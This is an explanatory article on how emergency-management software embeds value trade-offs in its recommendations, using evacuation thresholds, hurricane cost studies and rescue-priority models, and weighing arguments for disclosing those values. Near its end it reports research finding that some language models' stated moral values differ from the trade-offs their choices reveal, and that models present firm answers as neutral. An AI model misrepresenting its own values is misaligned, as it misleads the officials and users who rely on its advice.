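# Reliance on algorithmic advice in emergencies, and whether stating its value assumptions helps

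## Emergency decisions and the machines that advise on them

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, ranking or alert that software produces for a person who makes the final decision. The software may use a simple rule, a statistical model or an AI system. In emergencies, it advises officials deciding whether to evacuate a town, dispatchers deciding whether to send an ambulance, medics choosing whom to treat first, and residents reading an alert on a phone. Each piece of advice combines a forecast of what will happen with a judgement about which outcomes matter more.

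Suppose that at six in the evening, a county emergency manager's screen shows a 30% chance that a levee will fail overnight and recommends evacuating the 8,000 people who live behind it. Given enough floods, someone can check the forecast by seeing whether levees failed about three times in ten when the software showed 30%. The recommendation also depends on a judgment by the system's designers that a 30% chance of a flood justifies moving 8,000 people at night, which costs money and puts frail nursing-home residents at risk on the road.

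A choice of that kind, about how much of one good to give up for another, is a value trade-off. Here it takes the form of a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a system recommends action. For the same river and the same forecast, the manager sees a recommendation to evacuate if the threshold is 20% and to wait if it is 40%. Other systems use value weights, numbers that set how much each goal or group counts, such as how far the nursing home's safety outweighs delay for everyone else. Value match is the degree to which the system's trade-offs agree with the manager's own. A manager who would evacuate at 10% is a poor match for a system with a threshold of 40%, even if both use the same forecast.

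### What the systems advise on

In an emergency, someone has to collect information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Most AI in the field helps with the first two steps. Warnings are the most familiar product. According to Google's own account, Matias and Brandt's *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (2026), its models predict urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. The person who receives a warning decides how to respond, but someone must first decide how likely a flood has to be before an alert goes out.

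Damage maps bear more directly on the choice of action. CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, analyses drone images and colours each building on a map by how badly the disaster has damaged it. Its developers say this takes minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours, and responders use the maps and spreadsheets to set priorities. Texas A&M (2026) reports that 125 responders from 63 agencies have trained on it, and that agencies used it in Florida and Pennsylvania after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. However, the people who most need help aren't always in the most damaged buildings. A lightly damaged house may hold someone who depends on an oxygen machine, and a team that visits houses in order of damage will reach that person late.

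The Seattle Fire Department has run a program from the Danish company Corti on all emergency medical calls since December 2023, without public disclosure or review by the city council, as Constantin reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). The program prompts dispatchers to route some callers to a nurse line for less serious problems. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said the department uses it because call load is rising and units are limited, and confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Scoggins also acknowledged a gap in how the department tracks the calls.

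In 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that AI on medical calls would pose equity risks and recommended sharing details with the public (The Daily Chronicle, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026). The memo listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, and experts have since called for the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation (FireRescue1, *Tech officer*, 2026). Much of this dispute concerns accuracy and secrecy, but sending a caller to a nurse also involves a trade-off, because it keeps an ambulance free for the next emergency while adding some risk for the caller. Any rule for when to prompt the transfer sets how much of that risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down.

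Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure combines daily use with mere interest, so it is not the share of centres where software directs ambulances. The 740 emergency communications professionals in the survey also thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating, and handling non-emergency calls.

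Some of the most value-laden advice comes from models still in research. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) describes a model that predicts how several fires will develop under different levels of suppression and recommends where to send crews. US agencies already use AI to detect and monitor fires, but Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told Falconer that nobody yet knows how far such research will help with decisions. Fallon said a model can miss, for example, a group of residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to leave. Evacuation routing is at an earlier stage. The model in NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026) finds safe routes through a single-storey building, and its developers are working on a version for several floors.

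### Why emergency decisions are different

Planners normally spend more time on decisions with more far-reaching consequences. A city may spend years planning a flood wall because the wall will stand for generations. In a crisis, an official may have only an hour to make a choice whose effects last decades, and waiting for better data is sometimes the worst option.

In the first hours, officials must also make many decisions almost at once, such as which shelters to open, which roads to close and where to send crews, based on incomplete and contradictory reports. Under this load, people tend to focus on what is local and immediate and think less about long-term effects and how harm falls on different groups. An algorithm's recommendation includes a choice about how to distribute that harm, so officials are least likely to examine the system's trade-offs when those trade-offs take effect.

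Many actions taken in an emergency are irreversible. General guidance on keeping humans in control of AI favours small steps that a user can undo, but such steps are often unavailable in an emergency. Once a helicopter has flown to one roof, for example, the time it could have spent reaching another is lost. Early errors can also persist, because people interpret later reports in light of what they have already decided.

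In a flood, the county, the fire service, hospitals, volunteers and thousands of residents all act on their own information and priorities, and their roles shift as the event unfolds. "The user's values" may therefore mean several incompatible things. Much of the older research on automation is instead about one operator using one machine, such as a pilot using a cockpit system.

Finally, there is often no correct answer to check the decision against. If the manager evacuates and the levee holds, that does not make the evacuation a mistake, because a levee with a 30% chance of failing will hold seven times in ten. Later measurements also cannot show whether a 30% chance was enough to justify moving 8,000 people. That depends on how to weigh lives against a night of disruption and danger on the road, which reasonable people disagree about.

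### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to the adviser's mistakes, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice in general, argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. For example, a manager may distrust the software but follow it because no other forecast is available in time. Another may trust it because it usually agrees with the manager's own hunches, and still overrule it in a particular emergency.

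Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the advice, which gives four cases.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Bad advice** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to over-reliance on algorithmic advice. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, leads to under-reliance.

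Emergency advice can be bad in two ways. The forecast may be wrong, or it may be right but the advice may rest on a trade-off that the responsible official would reject on reflection. Experiments usually score advice against a known answer, so they detect wrong forecasts but not unacceptable trade-offs. In most of them, a manager who follows an accurate system with the wrong threshold would count as a success.

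The four cases also don't show whether the advice made any difference. A manager who follows a recommendation to evacuate may have already decided to evacuate before seeing it. Raees and Papangelis therefore describe a stricter approach, which counts only cases where the person's first decision and the advice disagree. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their decision despite incorrect advice. A person who always defers gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

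For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first guesses that 200 households will need transport. The software estimates 600, and the manager settles on 300. The weight of advice is (300 − 200) ÷ (600 − 200), or 0.25, so the manager moved a quarter of the way toward the software's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the formula then divides by zero.

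The number measures how much the advice influenced the manager, not whether the advice was good. If 600 households needed transport, a weight of 0.25 was far too low. If the true figure was 220, the manager would have done better to ignore the software, because the first guess missed by 20 and the final one by 80. The formula also requires an estimate made before the advice appeared. Experimenters can arrange that, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to decide first and then showed them the advice. In a control room, the alert and the recommendation may arrive together, leaving no first estimate to record.

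### Three things a system can disclose

Calls for "transparency" in AI conflate different kinds of information. A system can disclose how it reached its forecast, for example that the river gauge upstream is rising fast and the soil is saturated. It can disclose how certain the forecast is, for example that the 30% could plausibly be anything from 15% to 45%. Or it can disclose the value trade-offs its recommendation assumes, and only this is value transparency. The system might recommend evacuation above a 20% chance of failure because its designers accepted about four unnecessary evacuations for every necessary one. Without being told this, a manager could have all the gauge readings and the error range and still not know why the system recommends leaving now.

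Researchers have worked mainly on the other two, with modest results. The measures that Raees and Papangelis list as having no effect on appropriate reliance include explanations that cite similar examples or influential features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Measures that made people think harder, such as a second opinion, did better. They do not list stating the system's values among the common measures. This evidence comes from other settings and may not apply to a trained dispatcher with a caller on the line, since lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies and seven studies used simulated AI.

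Disaster research has not yet filled the gap. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies of people and AI working together in disasters and sorts them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Most of the results it reports describe the software or propose a framework. One model for allocating temporary housing reached 85% classification accuracy. AIDR, a platform that sorts social media posts during crises, was used in the response to an earthquake in Pakistan. The review reports that it scored 80% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates relevant from irrelevant items, where guessing would score 50%. Neither figure measures whether responders acted on the output or whether they should have.

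One of the few numbers on reliance in the review comes from a user experiment on time pressure by Rastogi and colleagues. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds to answer and 67% of the time if they had 25. The finding may carry over to emergencies, where time is also short, but it does not come from a real operation. Domfeh and Dancy call for tests of explanations in live deployments, because nobody fully understands how well explanations work under stress. They leave the alignment of such systems with human values to future research.

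In the meantime, designers and agencies have to decide how to handle the trade-offs in their systems, and there are three competing views. The first is that a system should state its trade-offs openly, so that the person deciding can see them and correct for them. The second is that the system's trade-offs should match the decision-maker's, so that the decision-maker would endorse its recommendations. The third is that software should supply forecasts and options and leave the choice between values to people.

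## How a value judgement gets into a recommendation

The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order an evacuation. The cost-loss rule gives the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability of the hazard, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting avoids if the hazard arrives. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard stays away and L if it comes, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

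p × L > C

and dividing both sides by L gives

p > C/L.

The decision threshold is C/L. The forecast supplies p, while C and L come from estimates of the consequences and from choices about which consequences to count and how much weight to give them.

L includes only the losses that the action prevents. An evacuation saves people who would have drowned but doesn't stop their houses from flooding, so L excludes damage to the houses. The rule also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, for whom a 10% chance of losing $600 million is as bad as a certain loss of $60 million. An official who considers a rare catastrophe worse than its average cost would act at a lower probability.

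### One forecast, two recommendations

Suppose a hurricane is approaching a coastal county, and two companies sell evacuation software. One company counts only short-term costs, such as travel, lodging and lost working days. It puts C at $60 million and L at $600 million, so its threshold is 60/600, or 0.10. The other company agrees about L but also counts the income that residents and businesses lose over the next two years because some people come back late. This raises C to $150 million and the threshold to 0.25.

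The forecast gives a 15% chance of a deadly flood, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.15 × $600 million, or $90 million. The short-term system recommends leaving because this is more than $60 million, while the long-term system recommends waiting because it is less than $150 million.

Now suppose the county's official believes that lasting income losses should count, but has only the short-term system and follows its recommendation. The system's values have misled the official, even though the forecast contains no error. By the official's own values, the county has spent $150 million to avoid an expected loss of $90 million.

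The two systems give different recommendations only when the forecast is between 10% and 25%. At 5% both recommend waiting, and at 40% both recommend leaving, so a poor value match does no harm in those cases.

The short-term system also allows more false alarms than the long-term one. For forecasts right at the threshold, it allows about nine unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one, compared with three for the long-term system.

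L depends on a further judgement, because someone has to express deaths in dollars. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. $600 million represents about 54 deaths at $11.2 million each, a figure from the hurricane research below. If the short-term company halved the value per death, L would fall to $300 million and its threshold would double to 0.20. Its system would then recommend waiting at a forecast of 15% too.

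### What real evacuations cost

For a long time, the usual figure for C was a rule of thumb, "one million dollars per mile" of evacuated coastline. Whitehead called it the only estimate available in *One Million Dollars per Mile?* (2003). Under this rule, evacuating 60 miles of coast would give the $60 million in the example, regardless of how many people lived there or how strong the storm was. Whitehead used a survey of North Carolina residents to get better figures, which ranged from $1 million to $50 million per storm in 1999 dollars.

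In *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) used phone location data from eight coastal states in the US Southeast between 2018 and 2023 to estimate how much a hurricane increased travel to unaffected counties, and how much each extra dollar of travel cost reduced it. The ratio of the two effects shows what people were willing to pay to get away. Under a mandatory order, this was about $11 per person, averaged over the whole population, including those who stayed. Multiplying such averages by the number of adults affected gave totals of $11 million to $120 million per storm. These totals leave out lodging and food, so Gellman and colleagues consider them conservative.

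They then compared these costs with the value of the deaths in each storm, at $11.2 million per death. Four of their twelve hurricanes show how widely the comparison varies.

| Hurricane | Evacuation cost | Deaths | Value of deaths | Evacuation cost as share of value of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian (2022) | $120.3 million | 152 | $1,702 million | 7% |
| Ida (2021) | $22.9 million | 96 | $1,075 million | 2% |
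| Idalia (2023) | $73.7 million | 5 | $56 million | 132% |
| Nicole (2022) | $97.3 million | 5 | $56 million | 174% |

The table counts people who died despite the evacuations, while L is the value of the deaths that the evacuations prevented, so the table cannot show whether officials evacuated too many people for Nicole and Idalia. At these prices, the Nicole evacuation was worth its cost if it prevented nine deaths. Gellman and colleagues warn against judging any single storm from their figures, because nobody knows how many people would have died without the orders.

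Kaplan's *Should We Flee?* (2026) estimates the effects of evacuation orders. Simply comparing counties would mislead, because officials order evacuations where they expect the worst damage. Kaplan therefore uses instrumental variables, which rely on differences in who received an order that are unrelated to how badly the storm hit. Evacuated counties had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties that did not evacuate. They also had lower personal income, less employment and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm, probably because people in wealthier neighbourhoods were slow to return.

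Kaplan then applied a threshold rule to orders from 2016 to 2022. It found that 64% of them were justified on mortality benefits alone, but only about a quarter were when lasting economic costs were also counted. The largest orders still passed, with benefits far above their costs, but the typical order failed. So for roughly four orders in ten, the verdict depends on whether the analyst includes those costs.

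Gellman and colleagues expected evacuation to be a purely short-term cost, but Kaplan's estimates suggest otherwise. Further research could settle that factual dispute, but not how much lost income should count against a death. An official could accept every estimate in Kaplan's working paper and still think the orders were right. The right weight for lost income may also depend on the official's position, since income that leaves one county may reappear in another, and a national agency would have less reason to count it. The user of a finished system sees none of this, because the facts and judgements are combined in a single number, C.

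### What the model predicts

Someone has to decide what the software should predict before anyone can set a threshold. According to *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025), authorities use at least two US government models to help position rescue teams. PAGER, from the US Geological Survey, forecasts casualties within minutes of an earthquake. Hazus, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, projects structural damage from an approaching storm. Teams that follow a damage forecast, like those that follow CLARKE's damage maps, may go first to places where few people are in danger.

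In September 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University announced a tool that ranks neighbourhoods for search and rescue after a hurricane. It is meant for the first 48 to 72 hours, when responders arrive from all over the country and know little about the area. According to NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026), the tool combines census data on who would have trouble leaving and National Flood Insurance Program data on where flooding is likely. The aim is to find the areas most likely to contain people who need rescuing.

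This aim leaves open whether the tool should count people, households or danger to life. The first author, Leavitt, a Coast Guard officer, had described a model for the same purpose in a master's thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies* (2025). Leavitt trained it on requests for help that the Cajun Navy, a group of volunteers with boats, collected during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Each census tract, a small area used for population statistics, received a 1 if it had at least one request (513 tracts) and a 0 if it had none (652 tracts).

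A tract where one family asked for help therefore counted the same as a tract where a hundred did, and a family stuck in a dry upstairs room counted the same as one on a roof. Leavitt lists the number of people and the urgency of their need as future work. Three invented neighbourhoods show how much could depend on these two factors.

| Neighbourhood | Chance of at least one request | Expected number needing rescue | Expected deaths without rescue |
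|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 90% | 3 | 0.1 |
| Old Town | 60% | 40 | 0.5 |
| Hillcrest, with a nursing home | 40% | 6 | 2 |

Three models could all be perfectly accurate and still recommend sending the first boat to different places. A model that predicts requests recommends Riverside, one that predicts the number of people recommends Old Town, and one that predicts deaths recommends Hillcrest.

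The training data also determine whose need is visible. The Cajun Navy requests came from people who knew about the reporting tool and could use it, and Leavitt acknowledges that they probably don't represent everyone in need. If a tract's residents were stranded but never got through, the tract appears in the data as a place that needed no help. Similarly, Gellman and colleagues used flood insurance claims to measure flooding, and note that they could not observe it where nobody had a policy. A rescue tool that relies on claims may underestimate need in neighbourhoods where few people can afford insurance.

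Leavitt's model classified 65% of tracts correctly. Predicting that no tract needed help would have been right 55% of the time, but Leavitt argues that the fairer comparison is with assuming that every tract needs help, which is closer to what responders do now and would have been right 45% of the time. Leavitt also treats a wasted trip as less serious than a missed person, which amounts to choosing a low decision threshold.

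That choice is harder to defend when boats are scarce, as Leavitt recognises. If every boat is busy, a crew on a wasted trip can't make a rescue elsewhere, so C must include any lost rescue as well as fuel and time. The thesis also leaves it unclear how far the model reflects the stated preference. The methods chapter uses "Type II" for missed people, while the discussion uses it for wasted effort. Tuning reduced Type I errors from 0.285 to 0.231 and left Type II errors steady. If the labels in the methods chapter are right, tuning reduced false alarms but did not reduce how often people were missed.

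### Weights on several goals

Many decisions involve more than two options and more than one goal. The usual approach is to give each goal a value weight and add up the results. Suppose a county is choosing between two flood-protection plans. The cheaper plan costs $20 million and leaves three expected deaths. The safer one costs $50 million and leaves one. If w is the weight on a death in millions of dollars, the totals are

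cheaper plan: 20 + 3w

safer plan: 50 + w

and the plan with the lower total wins. The totals are equal when w is 15. With a weight of $11.2 million per death, software would recommend the cheaper plan (53.6 against 61.2). With a weight of $20 million it would recommend the safer one (70 against 80).

Categories can also act as weights. *A Method for Rapid Area Prioritisation in Flood Disaster Response* (2025) divides a study area along the Rhine into map tiles and labels each one "high priority", "priority", "exposed" or "safe". About 5% of tiles were high priority, often because they contained a care facility in the flooded area, and another 14% were priority. Tiles marked "exposed" also contain buildings at risk, but the method treats them as able to wait. The map shows no numerical weights, yet such a rule can put a care home ahead of a larger number of people in ordinary houses.

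Some of the best evidence on the weights that officials themselves would use comes from surveys about flood planning. In *How Public Managers Make Tradeoffs Regarding Lives*, Roberts, Velotti and Wernstedt (2021) asked a national sample of US local government managers to choose between hypothetical flood plans that differed in features such as cost, property damage and lives lost. The managers accepted some additional deaths in return for improvements on other features, including lower cost.

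The same researchers later surveyed more than 600 urban planners and emergency managers in 47 states (*Values From the Frontlines*, Wernstedt, Velotti and Roberts, 2025). They used a mixed logit model, which estimates from people's choices how much each feature of a plan matters to them and allows the weights to differ from person to person. Both professions preferred plans with lower costs, fewer deaths and less damage. Emergency managers more strongly favoured reducing deaths and overall damage, while planners more strongly favoured limiting damage in lower-income areas. Software that used one profession's weights would therefore match the other's values somewhat poorly, even within the same county government.

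It is less clear how priorities differ between professions. The conference version of *How Public Managers Make Tradeoffs Regarding Lives* compared four professions and found that public works managers were the most averse to deaths, while emergency managers' choices showed no significant relationship with deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 result. Both surveys also concerned hypothetical long-term protection, and officials might choose differently when a levee is about to fail.

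Designers have few better sources for weights. Official hazard plans seldom specify what to give up to save lives, according to the American Planning Association's *Lives Are Not the Only Thing That Matters in Hazard Planning* (2026). Designers can ask officials directly, but the answers depend on the wording. Roberts and Wernstedt (2019), in *Decision Biases and Heuristics Among Emergency Managers*, surveyed county emergency managers across the US and found them more averse to risk when a question described outcomes as gains rather than losses. A designer who asks how many residents each plan would save may therefore get different weights from one who asks how many would die.

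### Limits on who gets what

A designer can also forbid certain allocations. Suppose a county has ten rescue boats and two flooded districts. Each boat can rescue three people an hour in the north, where the houses are close together, and two an hour in the south. Software that maximises rescues sends all ten boats north, and they rescue 30 people an hour. If the designer adds a rule that each district must receive at least four boats, six go north and four go south, and the total falls to 26 people an hour.

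The rule results in four fewer rescues an hour. Many people would accept this to avoid abandoning the south, and others would not, but users can't weigh the trade-off if the screen shows only "six north, four south". Because the rule is a limit, it keeps four boats in the south even if each could rescue ten people an hour in the north. If the system gave fairness a weight instead, a large enough gain in the north could still draw every boat there.

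People can also mean incompatible things by "fair". In the conference version of the flood-planning study, managers preferred losses spread equally across a county to losses concentrated in either rich or poor areas. The planners in the 2025 survey instead gave extra protection to lower-income areas. A system that enforced equal losses would reject some of the plans those planners liked best.

### Losses that the calculation leaves out

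A designer who leaves out a loss gives it a weight of zero, and can do so unintentionally because some losses are much easier to price than others. *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that benefit-cost analysis expresses everything in money, so the losses of the rich will almost always outweigh those of the poor. A flood that destroys a luxury car does more damage in dollars than one that destroys an old car, but the owner of the old car may be unable to replace it and so have no way to get to work.

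Most disaster risk assessments also ignore the hardship of displacement and count direct economic losses, according to PreventionWeb's *New computer model can predict the length of a household’s displacement*. Nicole Paul of University College London, who led the work on that model, says the usual measure often makes the wealthiest look most at risk, although poor and marginalised people often have the greatest needs in recovery. An agency that used such an assessment to place its relief supplies could send them to wealthier areas instead of to the people who need them most.

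People who manage floods can name many more losses of this kind. For *Assessing economic impacts of Compound Coastal Water Events*, Kruse (2026) held two workshops with planners, emergency managers and public officials in rural eastern North Carolina. The study groups the consequences of flooding into five categories, which include lost livelihoods, poorer health, weakened community ties, damaged ecosystems and closed businesses, and finds that the less tangible consequences are hard to capture in standard economic models.

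Leaving out a cost of evacuating lowers the threshold and leads to more evacuations, as with the short-term system in the hurricane example, while leaving out a harm that evacuation prevents raises the threshold and leads to fewer. Suppose the company behind the long-term system realised that it had counted only deaths, and added $600 million for the injuries and trauma that an evacuation would prevent. L would rise to $1.2 billion and the threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. With the forecast still at 15%, the system would recommend leaving.

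## The case for stating the values openly

When the long-term company added injuries and trauma to its calculation, its recommendation changed from waiting to leaving, even though the forecast stayed at 15%. An official who saw only the two recommendations couldn't tell whether the storm had worsened or the company had changed what it counted. Advocates of value transparency want to solve this problem. Most of them write about scientists who advise governments on chemicals and climate, and some write about chatbots, so their arguments come from outside emergency management.

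### Disagreements about facts and about values

Suppose the county's emergency manager and fire chief disagree about the short-term system's recommendation to leave. If the chief thinks the chance of a deadly flood is nearer 5% than 15%, they should call the forecasters. The forecasters can't help if both accept the 15% but the chief thinks two years of lost income should count. If the two see only the recommendation, they may spend an hour arguing about the chance of a flood when they actually disagree about whether lost income should count, or the reverse.

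Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, describe a similar dispute among toxicologists over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Eighteen journal editors accused the European Commission of ignoring basic toxicology, partly because they expected it to presume that these chemicals have no safe dose. Other scientists replied that the science supported that presumption. Some evidence pointed each way, and the two sides differed over how much of it a regulator needs before acting. That depends partly on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless chemical or to permit a harmful one. In a reply to a critic, *Transparency of Values in Science*, Elliott and Resnik (2014) agreed that the evidence is the same for everyone, but said that many policy disputes come from disagreement about how to interpret and weigh it.

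Elliott (2019) argues in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* that openness about such judgements can also make disagreement between experts look less suspicious. If two neighbouring counties respond differently to the same hurricane, residents may assume that one of them has made a mistake. But if the counties publish their evacuation thresholds, say 10% and 25%, residents can see that both accepted the same forecast but disagreed about what justifies an evacuation.

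### Borrowed authority

A forecaster knows more about storm surge than a county official, so the official has good reason to accept the 15%. But nobody at the software company knows better than the official how much a closed business should count against a death. When a single recommendation combines the forecast with that value judgment, the official may defer on both. Elliott and Resnik object to calls for policy based on "sound science" for a similar reason. Such calls appear to be only about good evidence, so they can hide a choice about how much proof to require while the public remains at risk.

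The same worry applies to language models, which answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (*Crocodile Tears*, 2025) ran four models, all since superseded, 15 times each on dilemmas such as whether a chief executive with a limited budget should pay for safer factories or less pollution. The models rated these choices as difficult. But according to the Ash Center's *Q & A* with Hubbard, they chose the same option in 87% of cases, whereas people tend to split about evenly. Hubbard infers that the models have a hidden hierarchy of values, and wants them to state their trade-offs and how they weigh different values instead of presenting themselves as neutral. A few business dilemmas are weak evidence for a general hierarchy. Even so, an official who asked such a model about an evacuation would receive a firm answer with no sign that a different ranking of values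 could reverse it.

### A right to the grounds

Residents bear some of the consequences of the county's decision, whether it moves them at midnight or leaves them in place. They have a claim to know the reasons for it, even if knowing them would not have changed the outcome. Philosophers call one version of this idea deliberative accountability, which requires whoever gives the advice to explain and justify it, and allows others to object. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, distinguishes it from mere transparency, where the information is available somewhere, and from publicity, where the audience can also understand it. A threshold in the appendix to a software contract meets only the weakest of these standards, transparency.

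Objections from outside can also improve the advice. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, gives the example of AIDS activists who, without rejecting medical science, challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. Similarly, residents who saw the short-term company's list of costs could point out that it omits the income people lose when they return late.

The philosopher Kristen Intemann combines several of these arguments. As Metzen explains, Intemann holds that stating values helps people trust experts who don't act against their interests, and exposes questionable assumptions so that they can be corrected. The aim is warranted trust, which is trust based on good reasons. An official who trusts the short-term system because it seems to contain no value judgements has a bad reason, even if its forecasts are accurate.

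### Four levels of disclosure

Disclosure can range from a slogan to a set of controls. The table shows four levels of disclosure for the short-term system, with the forecast still at a 15% chance of a deadly flood.

| Level | What the official sees beside "Leave" |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the goal | "Goal: to limit deaths and the cost of evacuation." |
| 2. Give the threshold or weights | "Threshold: 10%. Cost of evacuating: $60 million for travel, lodging and lost working days. Loss avoided: $600 million for 54 deaths." |
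| 3. Show where the advice flips | "The advice changes to waiting if evacuating costs more than $90 million, or if the loss avoided is below $400 million." |
| 4. Let the user change the weights | The same figures in boxes that the official can edit, with a new recommendation after each change. |

Designers can **name the goal** in one sentence, which the official can read in a few seconds. This helps little here, because the long-term system has the same goal but recommends waiting. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder, whom Metzen quotes, says that if people can't trace the effect of the values, transparency "doesn't amount to much more than a warning". Elliott thinks that even a warning has some value, because it tells people that other judgements could have led to a different conclusion.

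**Giving the threshold or weights** forces the designers to write down what they counted. The threshold alone would not be enough, because different estimates can produce the same figure. A cost of $150 million against a loss of $1.5 billion, for example, would also give 10%. An official who cares about lasting income losses can see that they were left out only by reading the itemised list. That takes two minutes, but the official must then work out whether including them would change the advice.

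**Showing where the advice flips** saves the official from doing this arithmetic. Waiting has an expected loss of $90 million at this forecast, so the advice changes once evacuating costs more than that. The official only has to judge whether lost income would add more than $30 million to the company's $60 million, without needing an exact figure. This comes close to Elliott's ideal, in which others can understand how different judgements would have changed the result.

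The designers have to rerun the calculation with different weights, which is easy for a two-number formula and slow for a detailed traffic simulation. Flip points can also falsely reassure the official if the screen shows them one at a time. Suppose the official would put the cost of evacuating at $80 million and the loss avoided at $480 million. Neither change alone reverses the advice, but the two together do, because waiting then has an expected loss of $72 million, which is less than the $80 million cost of leaving.

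**Letting the user change the weights** gives the official the most control but also requires the most work. The official must know what the numbers mean, have considered views about them, and resist adjusting them until the software recommends a decision already made. Two minutes is too short for that, so counties should set their weights before the hurricane season. A county that had entered its weights in spring would need only the flip point on the night. Parker and Lusk, in *Incorporating user values into climate services*, make a related proposal that providers of climate forecasts should find out which errors their users most want to avoid and take that into account when they build the product.

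The flip point is the most useful of the four for an official with two minutes, because it reduces a dispute about values to one comparison. Experiments are needed to find out whether officials would act on it.

### When openness damages trust

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, transparent or even honest. As Moore explains the argument, a layperson who accepts a scientist's claim assumes, first, that claims which meet scientific standards deserve acceptance and, second, that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' public claims to meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually accept the first assumption but doubt the second.

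Many people judge the institutions against a false picture of science, in which values play no part and researchers simply follow the evidence. When they see how scientists really work, they may mistake normal conduct for corruption. John's main example is "Climategate", the 2009 release of emails in which climate scientists wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline" and of keeping rivals' papers out of a major report. The emails looked terrible, but Moore says that on closer inspection they showed nothing like fraud. In such cases openness can lead people to reject claims they ought to accept. John therefore allows scientists to "well-lead" the public, guiding people to sound beliefs even if this requires hiding uncertainties and complications.

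An evacuation seems to strengthen John's case. A resident who believes that evacuation orders follow from science alone might learn that the software compared $60 million with 54 deaths, decide that the order is really about money, and stay at home. Nobody has time to teach the cost-loss rule while the storm approaches.

Intemann argues that this resident's loss of trust is unwarranted, and that concealment maintains the false picture that caused it. Concealment also produces trust that people would withdraw if they knew the truth. Moore adds that well-leading works only on people who already trust the experts and don't know what the experts are doing. A coastal county issues evacuation orders repeatedly, so residents have many chances to find out. Experts can also misjudge their audience. In a 1961 survey that Moore cites, 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to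 tell the patient, and some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves.

Moore also points out that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on representatives, journalists and campaign groups who have studied the matter more closely. A county could therefore publish its weights between emergencies for such groups to examine, and keep the alert on a resident's phone short.

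These replies don't fully justify disclosing these values to residents in the middle of a storm. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news increases trust, while openness about bad news reduces it. It proposes correcting the public's idealised picture of science, but that takes years and residents must decide that night. Emergency managers already weigh lives against disruption as part of their job, so they are unlikely to be shocked that software does the same. John's argument is therefore a good reason to leave dollar figures out of residents' phone alerts, but not to hide them from managers.

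Some residents may also lose trust because they understand the weights and disagree with them. In that case, openness has worked as its defenders intend, even if fewer people follow the order.

### Disclosure that misleads

A company can disclose its values and still mislead. It could sincerely say "Our system puts lives first" without telling the official about its 25% threshold. Disclosure may even make advice worse. Metzen describes two effects that psychologists and economists have discussed in connection with financial conflicts of interest. In moral licensing, advisers who have disclosed an interest feel freer to give biased advice because they have warned the audience. In strategic exaggeration, they overstate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. A software company that has published its threshold might similarly feel less responsible for choosing a good one.

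The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has raised a further risk of demanding reasons that everyone can understand. Experts who can't explain their real reasons to outsiders may invent others for public use, or make only decisions that are easy to justify. An experienced hurricane forecaster, for example, might act on a pattern that is hard to put into words and then cite a round number as the reason.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compares models' direct answers to moral questions with the weights that best explain their choices. For some models the two differ considerably, so a company that asked its model what it values and published the reply could misinform its customers without meaning to.

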